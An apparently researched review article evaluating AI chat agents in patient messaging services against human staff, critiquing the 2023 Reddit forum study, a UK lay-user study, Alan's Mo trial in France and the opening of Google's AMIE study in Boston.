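# AI agents in patient chat services: accuracy, safety and patient satisfaction compared with staff

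## What AI agents do in patient chat services, and how they are tested

In a patient chat service, patients of a clinic, hospital or insurer write questions and receive written answers. Doctors, nurses and office staff used to write all of those answers. Some providers now give part of the work to an AI agent, which is software that converses with a patient over several turns and chooses what to ask or say next. The software runs on one or more large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. Providers have a motive to use AI agents because patients are sending more messages, and each message adds to staff workload. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research which found that electronic messages from patients rose 1.6-fold around the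 COVID-19 pandemic and that each one added 2.3 minutes of work in the health record.

Services give agents quite different jobs and monitor them more or less closely, so there is no single answer to whether agents do this work as well as staff.

### Four tasks

The simplest job for an agent is answering administrative questions, such as how to book, whether a result is back and what to bring. A wrong answer mostly wastes time, though a wrong instruction about fasting can force staff to cancel an operation. Agents also give medical advice. The patient describes a symptom or asks about a medicine, and the agent explains what the symptom might be and what to do.

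An agent can also take a history before a visit. It asks about symptoms, past illnesses and current medicines, then gives the doctor a summary. The patient may get no advice from the agent, so the main danger is that it fails to ask an important question. Finally, an agent can sort patients by urgency, which clinicians call triage, and decide who can stay at home, who needs an appointment and who should go to an emergency department now. Rating a case too low is the more serious error because the patient could die, but rating many cases too high fills emergency rooms with people who did not need to come.

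Real conversations cross these boundaries. A patient who asks for a repeat prescription may mention chest pain in the second message. Even an agent for booking appointments therefore needs a way to hand the conversation to a member of staff or to emergency care (escalation).

### Four degrees of autonomy

Suppose a patient writes at nine in the evening: "I started amoxicillin on Monday. Since this morning I have an itchy rash on my chest. Should I stop?" The rash may be harmless or the start of a serious allergic reaction, and the patient has not said whether they have trouble breathing or a swollen face. The next step depends on how much the service lets the agent do alone.

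- Draft reply: the model writes an answer, and staff must approve or edit it before the patient sees it. A nurse opens the draft, notices that it does not ask about breathing, adds the question and sends it.
- Live review: the agent writes to the patient directly while a supervising clinician, a doctor or nurse who can correct it, stop it or take it over, follows the conversation. If the agent forgets to ask about breathing, the doctor at the screen steps in. Some services fix in advance the criteria for such an interruption, which is then a safety stop.
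- Review afterwards: the agent finishes the conversation by itself and advises the patient to stop the tablets and call the clinic. A doctor reads the transcript the next morning and phones the patient if something is missing. By then twelve hours have gone by.
- No routine review: nobody reads the conversation unless the agent escalates it or the patient complains.

Supervision protects the patient, but it makes the agent's own performance harder to measure. If a doctor corrects the agent during a chat, the final advice is the work of both, and evaluators cannot tell from a high score how the agent would have done alone. To judge that, they also have to count the corrections.

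### What evaluators measure

Accuracy is the share of an agent's answers, diagnoses or urgency ratings that agree with a reference. The reference is usually the judgement of doctors who have read the case, so measured accuracy depends on how those doctors reached agreement and how strictly they marked.

A potentially harmful error is a wrong statement or an omission that could plausibly lead to patient harm, whether or not harm followed. If the agent never asks the patient with the rash about breathing, it has made such an error, even if the rash fades overnight. A safety incident occurs when a patient comes to harm or somebody has to intervene to prevent it. If the patient's throat swells and the watching doctor calls an ambulance, that is a safety incident. Most errors don't lead to incidents, so a trial of several hundred conversations can record no incidents and still leave wide confidence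 limits around the true incident rate.

Satisfaction is how patients themselves judge the service, usually through a rating at the end of the chat. It is a useful measure, but patients have difficulty noticing when a friendly, clear answer is wrong. It also differs from an outside reader's opinion of how kind an answer sounds, which is important when interpreting the early research.

### Compared with which humans?

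The claim that an AI agent is "as good as a doctor" means little without a human baseline, which is the measured performance of staff doing the same task. Evaluators can get this baseline in several ways.

The most informative comparison is with the same service without the agent. Researchers assign some patients to the agent and others to the usual staff, ideally at random, and compare the outcomes. This design measures waiting times and abandoned chats as well as the quality of the answers. A cheaper design has staff answer the same questions as the agent and asks raters to compare the answers. It tests only the text, and staff who write for a study may take more or less care than on a working day.

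A third possibility is the diagnosis that a doctor enters in the patient's chart after an examination and tests. This is a good standard for measuring accuracy but a poor human baseline. An agent whose suspected diagnosis matches the chart in 80% of cases may be better or worse than a nurse in the same chat, and comparing them requires scoring the nurse against the same charts. The doctor may also have read the agent's summary before making the diagnosis, which makes agreement more likely. A published average, such as an error rate from other clinics, is the weakest baseline because the patients differ, and often the definition of an error does too.

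### Why exam scores do not settle the matter

A field evaluation tests a system with real patients who have real concerns, rather than with actors, invented cases or exam questions. Few such studies exist. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) mapped 557 studies of medical agents published between January 2022 and July 2026 and found that most of the evidence comes from public benchmarks, simulated settings, old records and small expert panels. In one exception, a French medical chat service tested an agent named Mo on its own patients in 2024.

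Exam questions are popular partly because they are easy to score, but they leave out much of the job. A typical question gives the complaint, history, examination findings and test results in one paragraph and offers a fixed set of diagnoses. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a paper on a Microsoft system, warns that this format can overstate competence and hide weaknesses such as settling on a diagnosis too early. In a chat, the agent doesn't start with all this information. The patient with the rash gave only three short sentences, which left out the facts that decide the case.

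### The forum comparison of 2023

Much of the early enthusiasm for using chatbots to answer medical questions goes back to a study by Ayers and colleagues. They drew 195 questions at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where volunteers whose credentials moderators have checked answer medical questions. Each question already had a physician's answer from October 2022. That December, the researchers pasted the same questions into ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. For each question, three health professionals from a small team read both answers, unlabeled and in random order, and chose the better one.

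Evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

The study's design explains part of these results. The physicians were unpaid volunteers typing on a forum, without the patient's records, and their answers averaged 52 words to the chatbot's 211. Length affected the ratings, since the preference for the chatbot fell to 62.0%, still a majority, among the longest quarter of the physicians' answers. The raters were also co-authors of the paper, no patients took part, and nobody checked the answers separately for accuracy or invented facts. In one published example, the raters' preference did not match their quality scores. A runner had hit their head on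 a metal bar, and a physician replied with a short list of warning signs. The raters gave this reply a higher average quality score than the chatbot's (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5), yet all three preferred the chatbot's reply.

Removing the labels may not have hidden who wrote the answers, either. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where physicians did better than the chatbot on questions about medicines, three evaluators recognised 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 chatbot answers as AI-written. Knowing or guessing the author affects the ratings. The online participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* also preferred the chatbot's forum answers, but they found an answer more empathetic when they believed a physician had written it, regardless of who actually had. Chatbot answers attributed to a physician received the highest empathy ratings.

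Newer models also do very well in this kind of comparison. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, assessors gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro more than 90% favourable ratings in nine of ten domains for its answers to Reddit health questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 in seven. Replies from physicians on the forum drew at least 45% unfavourable ratings in nine of the ten. Although the models had improved, they were still being compared with volunteers on a forum. In *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, Haimovich and Fazel (2026) rightly object that the 2023 figures reflect evaluators' ratings and measure neither clinical effectiveness nor patient satisfaction. As evidence about working patient chat services, the 2023 study is mainly of historical interest.

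### Who rated the empathy

The finding that chatbots show more empathy than healthcare professionals has held up fairly well for written replies. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the two on questions or messages from real patients. A chatbot scored significantly higher for empathy in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. Thirteen of the 15 studies, all of ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, had data that could be pooled. The average gap was 0.87 standard deviations in the chatbot's favour (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which the reviewers equate to about two points on a ten-point scale. The size of the gap varied widely between studies, so the average is a rough guide at best.

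None of the 15 studies collected ratings from the people who had asked the questions. The raters were clinicians, students, laypeople and patients standing in for other patients, who read the exchanges as observers. Fourteen studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question with five possible answers. The reviewers judged the risk of bias moderate in nine studies and serious in six. In two of those six, a human expert had reviewed the chatbot's output and blocked unsafe replies, so those studies' ratings do not reflect the chatbot alone.

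Chatbots can write replies that observers find warm, but only the patients of a working service can say whether they feel better served.

### When members of the public use the models

The best evidence that a model's knowledge does not automatically reach its user comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of ten medical scenarios to act out at home. One scenario described a student with a sudden, very severe headache. Participants chose a course of action on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the plausible conditions.

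The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or their usual method, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

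The control group chose the right course of action about as often as people who had a model, and had 1.76 times the odds of correctly naming a condition.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, far less often than when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that in 16 the user's opening message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was advised to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often failed to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct,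 and the share was hardly higher in the users' final lists.

The study checked two common shortcuts for testing such systems, the first of which was exam questions. The researchers picked 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a standard set modelled on medical licensing exams, and found almost no relation between a model's score on them and the results of the people who used it. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

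The other shortcut was the simulated patient, a second language model that plays the sick person. Simulated patients did better than real people, choosing the right course of action in 57.3% of 300 conversations. Their results were also far too uniform. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs were right or all ten were wrong. When simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people scored only two or three points higher, with wide margins of error. For naming conditions, the scores of simulated patients and real people were unrelated.

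The participants were paid £2.25 each and were not ill or frightened, so this was not a field evaluation. The comparison group consisted of laypeople with a search engine, so the study cannot rank the models against nurses or doctors. It also tested general-purpose chatbots, which mostly leave users to decide what to mention. An agent that interviews the patient, as a doctor does, might avoid much of the loss, and some systems now in clinics are designed to do this, but only testing such an agent with patients can show whether it works.

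The newest systems perform much better on simulated cases. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI reported in October that its system MAI-DxO, which asks questions and orders tests step by step, correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

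Most field studies of patient chat services tested older models than this, so their figures may understate current models' medical knowledge. Bean and colleagues found a gap between a model's medical knowledge and how well it helps people, and they say it is unclear whether better models will close it. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk with MAI-DxO and physicians will assess the same patients independently, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The company has not given a start date.

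## The Mo trial in a French medical chat service

Alan is a Paris-based health insurer that also runs medical services for its members, who numbered about 700,000 in October 2024. Since 2020, members have been able to message a doctor in the company's app from 7 a.m. to midnight every day. In the summer of 2024, Alan added an AI agent named Mo to this chat service. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which about half of the eligible patients could start with Mo, while the other half talked only with doctors.

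The researchers collected their data from 30 September to 20 October 2024. *Conversational Medical AI* first appeared on 19 November 2024, and its latest version dates from 10 April 2025. Mo ran on models from 2024 or earlier, and AI companies have since released much stronger ones.

The trial is still worth close study because patients rated their own conversations and the doctors were doing their normal job, which fills two gaps in the research on forum answers. The general practitioners (GPs) had been answering patients on the service for 2.8 years on average. In the first nine months of 2024, the service handled more than 58,000 conversations, 62% of them with GPs and the rest with specialists such as dermatologists and physiotherapists. The trial was also larger than the earlier pilots with real patients that Lizée and colleagues cite, which had between 19 and 34 participants.

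### Several models and three offline tests

Mo consists of several language models that run in parallel and do different tasks. Alan chose each model by weighing its medical knowledge, reasoning and writing style against speed, privacy rules and available capacity. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI developed the models, and Microsoft and Google host them under French rules for health data. Lizée and colleagues do not give the model versions or explain how the system divides up the work, so outsiders cannot rebuild Mo or work out which part caused an error.

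Before letting patients use Mo, the team tested it without live patients. In one test, the team gave each candidate model more than 800 multiple-choice questions from the national exam that decides which specialty a French medical graduate can enter. The team used the scores to decide whether and where to use each model. This test assessed the models individually, not Mo as a whole.

For another test, the team took anonymised conversations from the chat service and cut them off where a doctor was due to reply. Mo wrote the next message, and a physician judged its content, tone and behaviour. For the patient who developed a rash on amoxicillin, such a test might stop after the opening message and check whether Mo asks about breathing. If the conversation is cut later, the doctor's questions have already brought out the important facts, and Mo only has to use them. The team acknowledges that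 this test could not show whether Mo can lead a conversation and gather the information it needs.

To test whole conversations, the team built another agent to play the patient. It worked from a "patient card" listing the person's age, sex, medical history, underlying illness, circumstances and writing style. This let the team simulate any number of emergencies and rare illnesses, including cases the real service had not yet seen.

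Lizée and colleagues publish no scores from any of the three tests. Good scores would have been weak evidence of how Mo performs with real patients, as the results of Bean and colleagues later showed. The Mo team knew that offline tests have limits and released the agent in three stages over about four months. Alan's employees used it first. Then a small share of members got access, and a few GPs whom Alan had selected and trained to help develop Mo supervised it. In the last stage, Alan opened Mo to half of its members, and all the GPs on the service supervised it after specific training. The team moved from one stage to the next when Mo reached set milestones for safety and stability, which the paper does not specify.

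### How a conversation ran

Mo was available from 9 am to 11 pm, only in France and only in chats addressed to a GP. Patients first had to consent to a language model processing their health data. When a patient described a problem, Mo restated it and asked whether the patient wanted to start with Mo or wait for a doctor. If the patient did not answer within 15 minutes, a GP took over. The app showed messages from Mo and from doctors in different colours so that patients could tell them apart.

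Once a patient accepted, Mo replied within seconds and the patient saw each message immediately. A GP assigned to the conversation had to review every message from Mo within 15 minutes by choosing one of four icons. Three icons rated the message, and the fourth hid it. If the GP hid a message, the patient saw only that one had been there, while the GP could still read it and had to take over the conversation. The GP could also stop Mo at any time, even while it was composing a message, and Mo never resumed after that. In an emergency, the GP could call the patient.

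This arrangement falls between live review and review afterwards. Mo sent 1,265 messages during the trial, or about four per conversation. In the group that Alan offered Mo, the median wait for a reply was 0.2 minutes and patients took a median of 1.1 minutes to write back. Four exchanges at that pace take about five minutes, so a conversation could be over before the deadline for reviewing its first message. If Mo had told the patient with the rash to wait until morning, the patient might have read this and put the phone away before a doctor saw the message. Hiding it then would not have undone the advice, and the doctor would have had to phone. Lizée and colleagues state that the GPs met the 15-minute deadline, but they do not report how quickly the doctors typically read a message, which would show how much protection the reviews gave.

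As a stronger safeguard, the GP had to read the whole exchange after each conversation with Mo, record an assessment and write to the patient, so that no patient would leave with only Mo's advice. In the closing message, the GP confirmed having followed the conversation, approved or added to Mo's advice and answered any remaining questions.

### From 1,566 conversations to 298

Only about a fifth of the conversations that patients started during Mo's hours became complete conversations with Mo.

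| Step | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Started while Mo was active | 1,566 |
| Out of scope | 640 |
| Eligible and randomised | 926 |
| Doctors only (control group) | 452 |
| Offered Mo | 474 |
| No answer to the offer within 15 minutes | 53 |
| Declined Mo | 81 |
| Accepted Mo | 340 |
| Left before the end | 42 |
| Completed with Mo | 298 |

Mo itself screened out conversations that were out of scope. It was supposed to leave questions about insurance or paperwork to people, along with any conversation showing signs of mental distress. Excluding distressed patients was sensible, but the trial therefore tested Mo only on conversations that Mo had classified as suitable. Lizée and colleagues do not report how often it misclassified conversations, but it seems to have missed at least one distressed patient. All control conversations had passed Mo's filter, yet the appendix describes a control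 patient who came with psychological distress and gave a poor rating. The doctor had neither redirected the patient nor offered options.

The authors emphasize the 81% acceptance rate, which they call higher than earlier research on attitudes to medical AI would suggest. That rate counts only patients who answered the offer. Of all patients who received the offer, 72% accepted and 63% completed a conversation with Mo. These rates are still high for people who had opened the app to talk to a doctor. Based on interviews with users, the authors attribute them to a carefully refined interface, openness about the use of AI and members' existing trust in Alan. They add that acceptance may be lower where patients do not already trust a digital service.

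The randomised patients were young, with an average age of 32. Three quarters were 36 or younger, the oldest was 67, and two thirds were women. Age and sex were nearly identical in the two groups. Alan's November 2024 blog post *Is AI ready for patients?* nevertheless called Mo a seemingly "universal solution" and described young people and seniors as equally represented. The trial's figures do not support this. They include very little data on older patients, who more often have several illnesses and take several medicines, and for whom a missed question about medication is more dangerous.

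The researchers also excluded all conversations in which a patient had attached a photo or document, which made the task easier because Mo never had to interpret a picture of a rash or a lab report. When they analysed patient ratings, they left out requests for prescriptions, sick notes and medical certificates, which the service could not provide. Patients who wanted one of these might well have been annoyed in either group, so leaving them out is defensible, but the remaining ratings come from a somewhat happier set of patients than the service had.

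### What patients reported

After the conversation, patients could answer four questions: how useful the conversation had been, how clear the information was, how much they trusted it, and how far they had felt heard and understood. Lizée and colleagues call the first measure "overall satisfaction" and the last "empathy". They report average scores and the share of patients who chose the top mark.

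| | Average, Mo group | Average, control group | Top mark, Mo group | Top mark, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.42 | 62% | 50% |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 3.73 | 3.62 | 76% | 64% |
| Trust (out of 4) | 3.63 | 3.65 | 67% | 68% |
| Empathy (out of 4) | 3.72 | 3.70 | 75% | 75% |

The trial found statistically significant differences in satisfaction and clarity (p < 0.05). If Mo made no difference, chance would produce gaps at least this large less than one time in twenty. The trial found no clear difference in trust or empathy.

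The empathy gap seen in the forum studies did not appear in this trial, where the patients who had asked the questions gave the ratings. The doctors on this service scored far higher than the forum volunteers. Three quarters of their patients gave them the top mark, which left little room for Mo to score higher. Lizée and colleagues interpreted the tie as favorable to Mo. They had expected Mo to lose some points because patients knew they were talking to software, and earlier research suggests that people trust a partner more when it seems human.

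The higher satisfaction among patients who talked with Mo may come partly from the extra attention they received, because the trial can't separate Mo's contribution from the doctor's. The survey link appeared at the end of the conversation, where the GP checked in. Patients who had talked with Mo were therefore rating an instant reply from software plus a personal message from a doctor who had read the whole conversation, while control patients were rating a doctor alone. The authors name the doctor's closing message as a likely reason why trust held up.

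The trial's comparison is the right one for a clinic that plans to add an agent and have its doctors keep reading every message. It doesn't show how the agent would perform without doctors, so a clinic that hopes to do without them can't use the scores as a guide.

Speed is another plausible reason for the higher ratings. Control patients waited a median of 4.8 minutes for each reply, compared with 0.2 minutes in the group that Alan offered Mo. Patients in that group also wrote back faster, after a median of 1.1 minutes instead of 2.8. Alan reported that 57% of patients' replies to Mo came within a minute, compared with 27% of their replies to doctors. The company suggests that people keep their phone in hand when answers come immediately, and then share more information. They very likely do keep their phone in hand, but the trial provides no evidence that they share more, because nobody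 measured how much patients disclosed or whether the advice improved as a result. The researchers also did not report how long it took to deal with a patient's problem.

### How firm the satisfaction result is

Patients rated only 20% of the eligible conversations, 17% in the Mo group and 24% in the control group. Lizée and colleagues say that 20% is typical for an in-app survey and that respondents and non-respondents did not differ significantly in age or sex. They acknowledge that other differences could have affected both whether patients responded and what score they gave.

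The Mo group's advantage in satisfaction is sensitive to missing ratings. The published percentages and averages are consistent with about 82 ratings in the Mo group and 108 in the control group. If the Mo group had responded at the same rate as the control group, it would have had about 32 more ratings. If those 32 ratings had averaged 4.0 out of 5, the advantage would have disappeared.

It is also unclear which patients gave the 82 ratings. By design, the Mo group consists of all 474 patients who were offered Mo, including the 134 who declined or did not answer and then talked only to a doctor. Two details suggest that the ratings cover this whole group: 82 is 17% of 474, which matches the response rate in the paper, and the appendix labels the group "Mo Proposed". But 82 is also 24% of the 340 patients who accepted Mo. This equals the control group's response rate, as one would expect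 if only ratings of conversations with Mo were kept. The abstract also describes the scores as those of "AI-assisted conversations".

If the 82 come from the whole group, the comparison is properly randomised, but some "Mo" ratings describe conversations in which Mo only made an offer. Mo's effect on the people who used it could then be larger than the published gap. If the 82 come only from patients who accepted, the two groups are no longer alike. People who insist on a doctor may be harder to please, and the analysis would have excluded them only from the Mo group. The paper's wording suggests that the 82 come from the whole group, but the numbers alone are not enough to confirm this.

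The statistical evidence for Mo's advantage in satisfaction and clarity is also weaker than it looks. Lizée and colleagues used the Wilcoxon test, which compares the ranking of scores in two groups, but do not state whether it was one-sided or two-sided. The usual two-sided version, run on counts rebuilt from their published figures, gives p-values of roughly 0.07 for satisfaction and 0.09 for clarity, both above the 0.05 threshold. A one-sided version, which tests only for an advantage in Mo's favour, gives p-values below 0.05. Rounding in the published figures could shift these values a little, but the result is clearly close to the threshold.

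The trial also compared four patient ratings without naming a main outcome in advance, and the paper reports no correction for multiple tests. Testing several ratings raises the risk that at least one difference looks significant by chance. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here would require a p-value below 0.0125. The paper gives only "p < 0.05", and the reconstructed p-values are well above the stricter threshold.

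The trial gives good evidence that patients who could start with Mo were about as satisfied as those who talked only with doctors, at least among patients who answered the survey. It gives rather weak evidence that they were more satisfied.

### How the doctors rated Mo

The evidence on accuracy and safety comes from the supervising GPs. They rated 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages positively and 45 (3.6%) as poor, and they hid three. Lizée and colleagues report that no harm came from the hidden messages, but they don't describe what was in them or how they followed up the patients. They also give no fixed criteria for hiding a message, so the count of three depends on what each doctor considered serious enough.

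For each of the 298 completed conversations, the GP also answered four questions. The doctors rated Mo's questions as good or excellent in 96% of conversations, its advice in 94% and its overall performance in 95%. Most of these ratings were "good", and only 12% of conversations were rated "excellent" on any of the three. The doctors found no inaccuracy in 95% of conversations. They found inaccuracies in the other 15 or so, including potentially dangerous ones in one conversation.

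The headline figure of 95% comes from a loosely worded question. Doctors were asked how the conversation had seemed overall and could choose between "Dangerous", "Laborious", "Satisfactory" and "Amazing" in the English version of the form. The paper presents the last two as "good" and "excellent". "Laborious" describes a conversation that drags, and a smooth chat with a small medical error could easily count as satisfactory. The separate ratings for advice and accuracy are better measures of medical quality.

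Those ratings have no human baseline. Nobody scored the doctors' messages in the control group, so it is impossible to tell whether an inaccuracy in 5% of conversations is better or worse than the service's usual standard. The doctors made mistakes too. The appendix describes the conversations with the lowest patient ratings, six from the control group and two from the Mo group. In one control conversation, a parent asked a clear question about a child, and the physician jumped to a diagnosis without answering it. In another, doctors told a worried parent to call the emergency number without asking anything further. In the worst-rated conversation with Mo, a patient wanted a specialist appointment for a problem that had lasted three years. Mo promised to help but gave no useful advice, and the patient chose the lowest mark on all four questions.

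These cases can't be used to calculate error rates, because the authors picked them by the patients' ratings. They do show that the trial could have had a second set of doctors score a sample of conversations from each group with the same form, since both groups used the same text channel. Mo's style might have revealed which group a conversation came from, but even an imperfectly blinded comparison would have provided a baseline.

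The doctor who rated a conversation had also supervised it and knew that Mo had written the messages. This could bias the ratings either way. A GP who had let a message stand might be reluctant to call it dangerous later, since that would mean admitting to a lapse in supervision, while some doctors may judge software more harshly than they would a colleague. Each conversation had one assigned rater, and the paper reports no check on whether two doctors would have agreed. It stresses that the raters were experienced in this kind of medicine. That is an advantage over raters who have never answered patients in a chat, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest in rating conversations they had supervised.

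The 298 conversations may also leave out some of the worst ones. A doctor who hid a message had to take over, which ended Mo's part of the conversation. Lizée and colleagues do not state whether such a conversation still counted as complete. If it did not, the three conversations with hidden messages are missing from the overall ratings, and the finding that doctors judged no conversation dangerous overall is less reassuring. The ratings also exclude the 42 patients who left before the end, some of whom may have lost patience with Mo or found their answer early.

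Alan described the outcome more favourably to its members than the paper does. The doctors flagged one conversation for potentially dangerous inaccuracies and removed three messages, but the company wrote in the blog post that no conversation had raised safety concerns, thanks to the doctors' supervision. Alan could accurately have written that the researchers knew of no patient who came to harm.

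In their discussion, Lizée and colleagues write more cautiously that the few cases in which a doctor had to step in confirm the need for supervision. They also acknowledge that three weeks of conversations may be too few to reveal rare but serious problems, and that illnesses typical of other seasons may be missing. Their call for longer studies is well founded, because with one dangerous case in 298, the true rate could be several times higher or far lower.

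The trial did not show whether Mo saved the doctors any work. The paper's first reason for building such an agent is the shortage of doctors, but for each conversation with Mo, a GP had to rate every message, read the whole exchange, fill in a form and write to the patient. This could take more or less time than conducting the conversation. The researchers did not report how long the doctors spent, and they list workload as one of the subjects for later studies.

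Alan's technology company paid for the research, and the paper discloses that five of the six authors were employees with stock options. Such ties are common in early tests of commercial systems and don't make the numbers wrong, but they are a reason for an independent team to repeat the trial, especially since many of the ratings came from doctors working on the same service.

### Mo since the trial

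Mo's trial had a few hundred users, but by May 2026 more than 500,000 members in France had access to it, according to Alan's *2026 Q1 Letter to shareholders* (2026). By the end of June, every adult the company insures there had access, according to Alan's *2026 Q2 Letter to Shareholders* (2026). One in ten members who have tried Mo use it every week. Alan also says engagement is about four times that of its human-run clinic, but it doesn't define engagement.

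Mo's job has changed along with its scale. It did not handle attachments in the trial, but by November 2025 members were sending it pictures of their skin and lab results, according to *Researching AI products* by Villeronce (2025), a user researcher at Alan. Villeronce describes a member who was anxious about a radiology report and asked Mo to explain it and help prepare questions for the doctor. Mo had also begun to message members a few days after a conversation to ask how they were, and 30% of the traffic to Alan's video consultations came from Mo. It now also handles insurance questions, which it had to leave to people in the trial. Alan gives the example of a member who began with a simple insurance question and had a specialist appointment within 48 hours.

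It is less clear how doctors now supervise Mo. In 2024 a doctor read every message and wrote to every patient who completed a conversation with Mo. The 2026 letters describe a different arrangement, in which Mo "flags sensitive situations to a doctor" and identifies cases that may need medical attention. This suggests that Mo now decides when a doctor looks at a conversation, though Alan does not say outright that it has ended the routine review. In July 2025, Alan's *2025 Q2 Letter to Shareholders* (2025) presented Mo as the foundation for "zero marginal cost healthcare", in which one more conversation costs practically nothing. That plan is hard to reconcile with having a GP read each message within 15 minutes.

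If the doctors no longer read everything, the 2024 results do not carry over to the current service. Patients rated conversations that included a doctor's closing message, and the safety record depended on doctors who could hide a message and take over. The trial only partly tested whether an agent can recognise for itself when it needs help. It did so through the filter for mental distress and paperwork, and the researchers did not report how well that filter worked.

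Alan has also become more cautious in describing what Mo does. Its *Mo Beta Program* (2026), with terms of use dated 13 March 2026, calls Mo experimental and states that it provides no diagnoses, medical consultations or treatment recommendations. Less than a year earlier, Alan had called it "our Dr. AI assistant" in the letter to shareholders. During the trial, GPs had rated whether Mo's recommendations were clear and appropriate, and had confirmed its medical guidance to patients. The new wording may reflect a narrower role or only a more careful legal description, but members who send in a lab report probably expect medical advice either way.

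These later documents do not include the names of the models that Mo now runs on, or figures for errors, escalations or safety incidents. The models have very likely changed since 2024, and newer ones may well make fewer mistakes, but Alan's public reports contain no measurement of this. In May 2026 Alan told shareholders that "81% of our members choose Mo", even when they had come looking for a doctor. That figure comes from the trial, in which 340 of the 421 patients who answered the offer during three weeks of autumn 2024 accepted it.

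## Google's AMIE before urgent care visits in Boston

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a Google AI agent that interviews patients by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. From April to November 2025, patients of a Boston primary care practice chatted with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment (here, a prompt visit for a new, non-emergency problem). A physician watched every chat live, whereas Mo's doctors had 15 minutes to review each message.

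In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), every patient used AMIE. No group had ordinary visits for comparison, so the results can't show whether AMIE made visits better or safer. Unlike the Mo researchers, the team set criteria in advance for stopping a chat, checked AMIE's diagnoses against patients' charts eight weeks later, and had doctors compare its work with that of the clinicians who saw the same patients.

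Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026), two of the study's leaders at Google, presented the results in March 2026 in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* and called the study the first of its kind. Schaekermann (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version in October in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The preprint describes the methods in detail.

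### Five phases of a chat

AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, without extra medical training. The team adapted its instructions using clinicians' feedback and trial conversations with simulated patients. During a chat, AMIE kept a running summary of the case, a ranked list of possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), a list of missing information and a draft plan for tests and treatment. It used these notes to choose its next question.

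The conversation has five phases. In the intake, AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint. It then takes a history, choosing questions based on the diagnoses it is considering. With the patient who developed a rash on amoxicillin, it might ask about breathing, earlier allergies and other new medicines. In the third phase, diagnostic validation, AMIE asks further questions to distinguish between the remaining diagnoses. It also summarises what it has understood and invites corrections, so patients can add facts they left out. Such omissions were common when Bean and colleagues had members of the public consult chatbots.

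AMIE gives its assessment only after that. It lists possible diagnoses and, if the patient asks, next steps the clinician may want to discuss, with disclaimers that these are tentative. In the last phase, it checks the patient's understanding and answers questions until the patient ends the chat, sometimes revising its list.

The research staff sent the transcript and an automatic summary to the clinician before the visit. AMIE also wrote a full management plan, but the team kept it for research and did not show it to the patient or the clinician. The study therefore did not test how patients fare when someone acts on AMIE's treatment plans. In earlier simulations, Google had tested a more cautious version that gave its diagnoses and plan only to a supervising physician.

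### Who took part

The practice, Healthcare Associates, belongs to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and has about 40,000 patients. Participants had to be adults already registered there, with English as their primary language and a single main complaint. The clinic's triage staff had already decided they did not need emergency care. No participant was sent to an emergency department, so the study did not test whether AMIE can recognise a real emergency and respond properly.

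The hospital's ethics rules excluded patients with a known pregnancy. The researchers also excluded mental health complaints because they had not tested AMIE on these, even in simulations. People who had only a phone could not take part because the supervising physician followed the chat through a shared computer screen.

The practice scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and 140 eligible patients agreed by phone to take part. Twenty of them never completed the consent form and six missed the chat, so 114 started it. One hundred completed the chat, and the analysis included the 98 of them who went on to their appointment. Brodeur and colleagues report enrolling about 10% of urgent care visits, which fits the 140 patients who agreed by phone. The 100 completed chats represent about 7% of visits.

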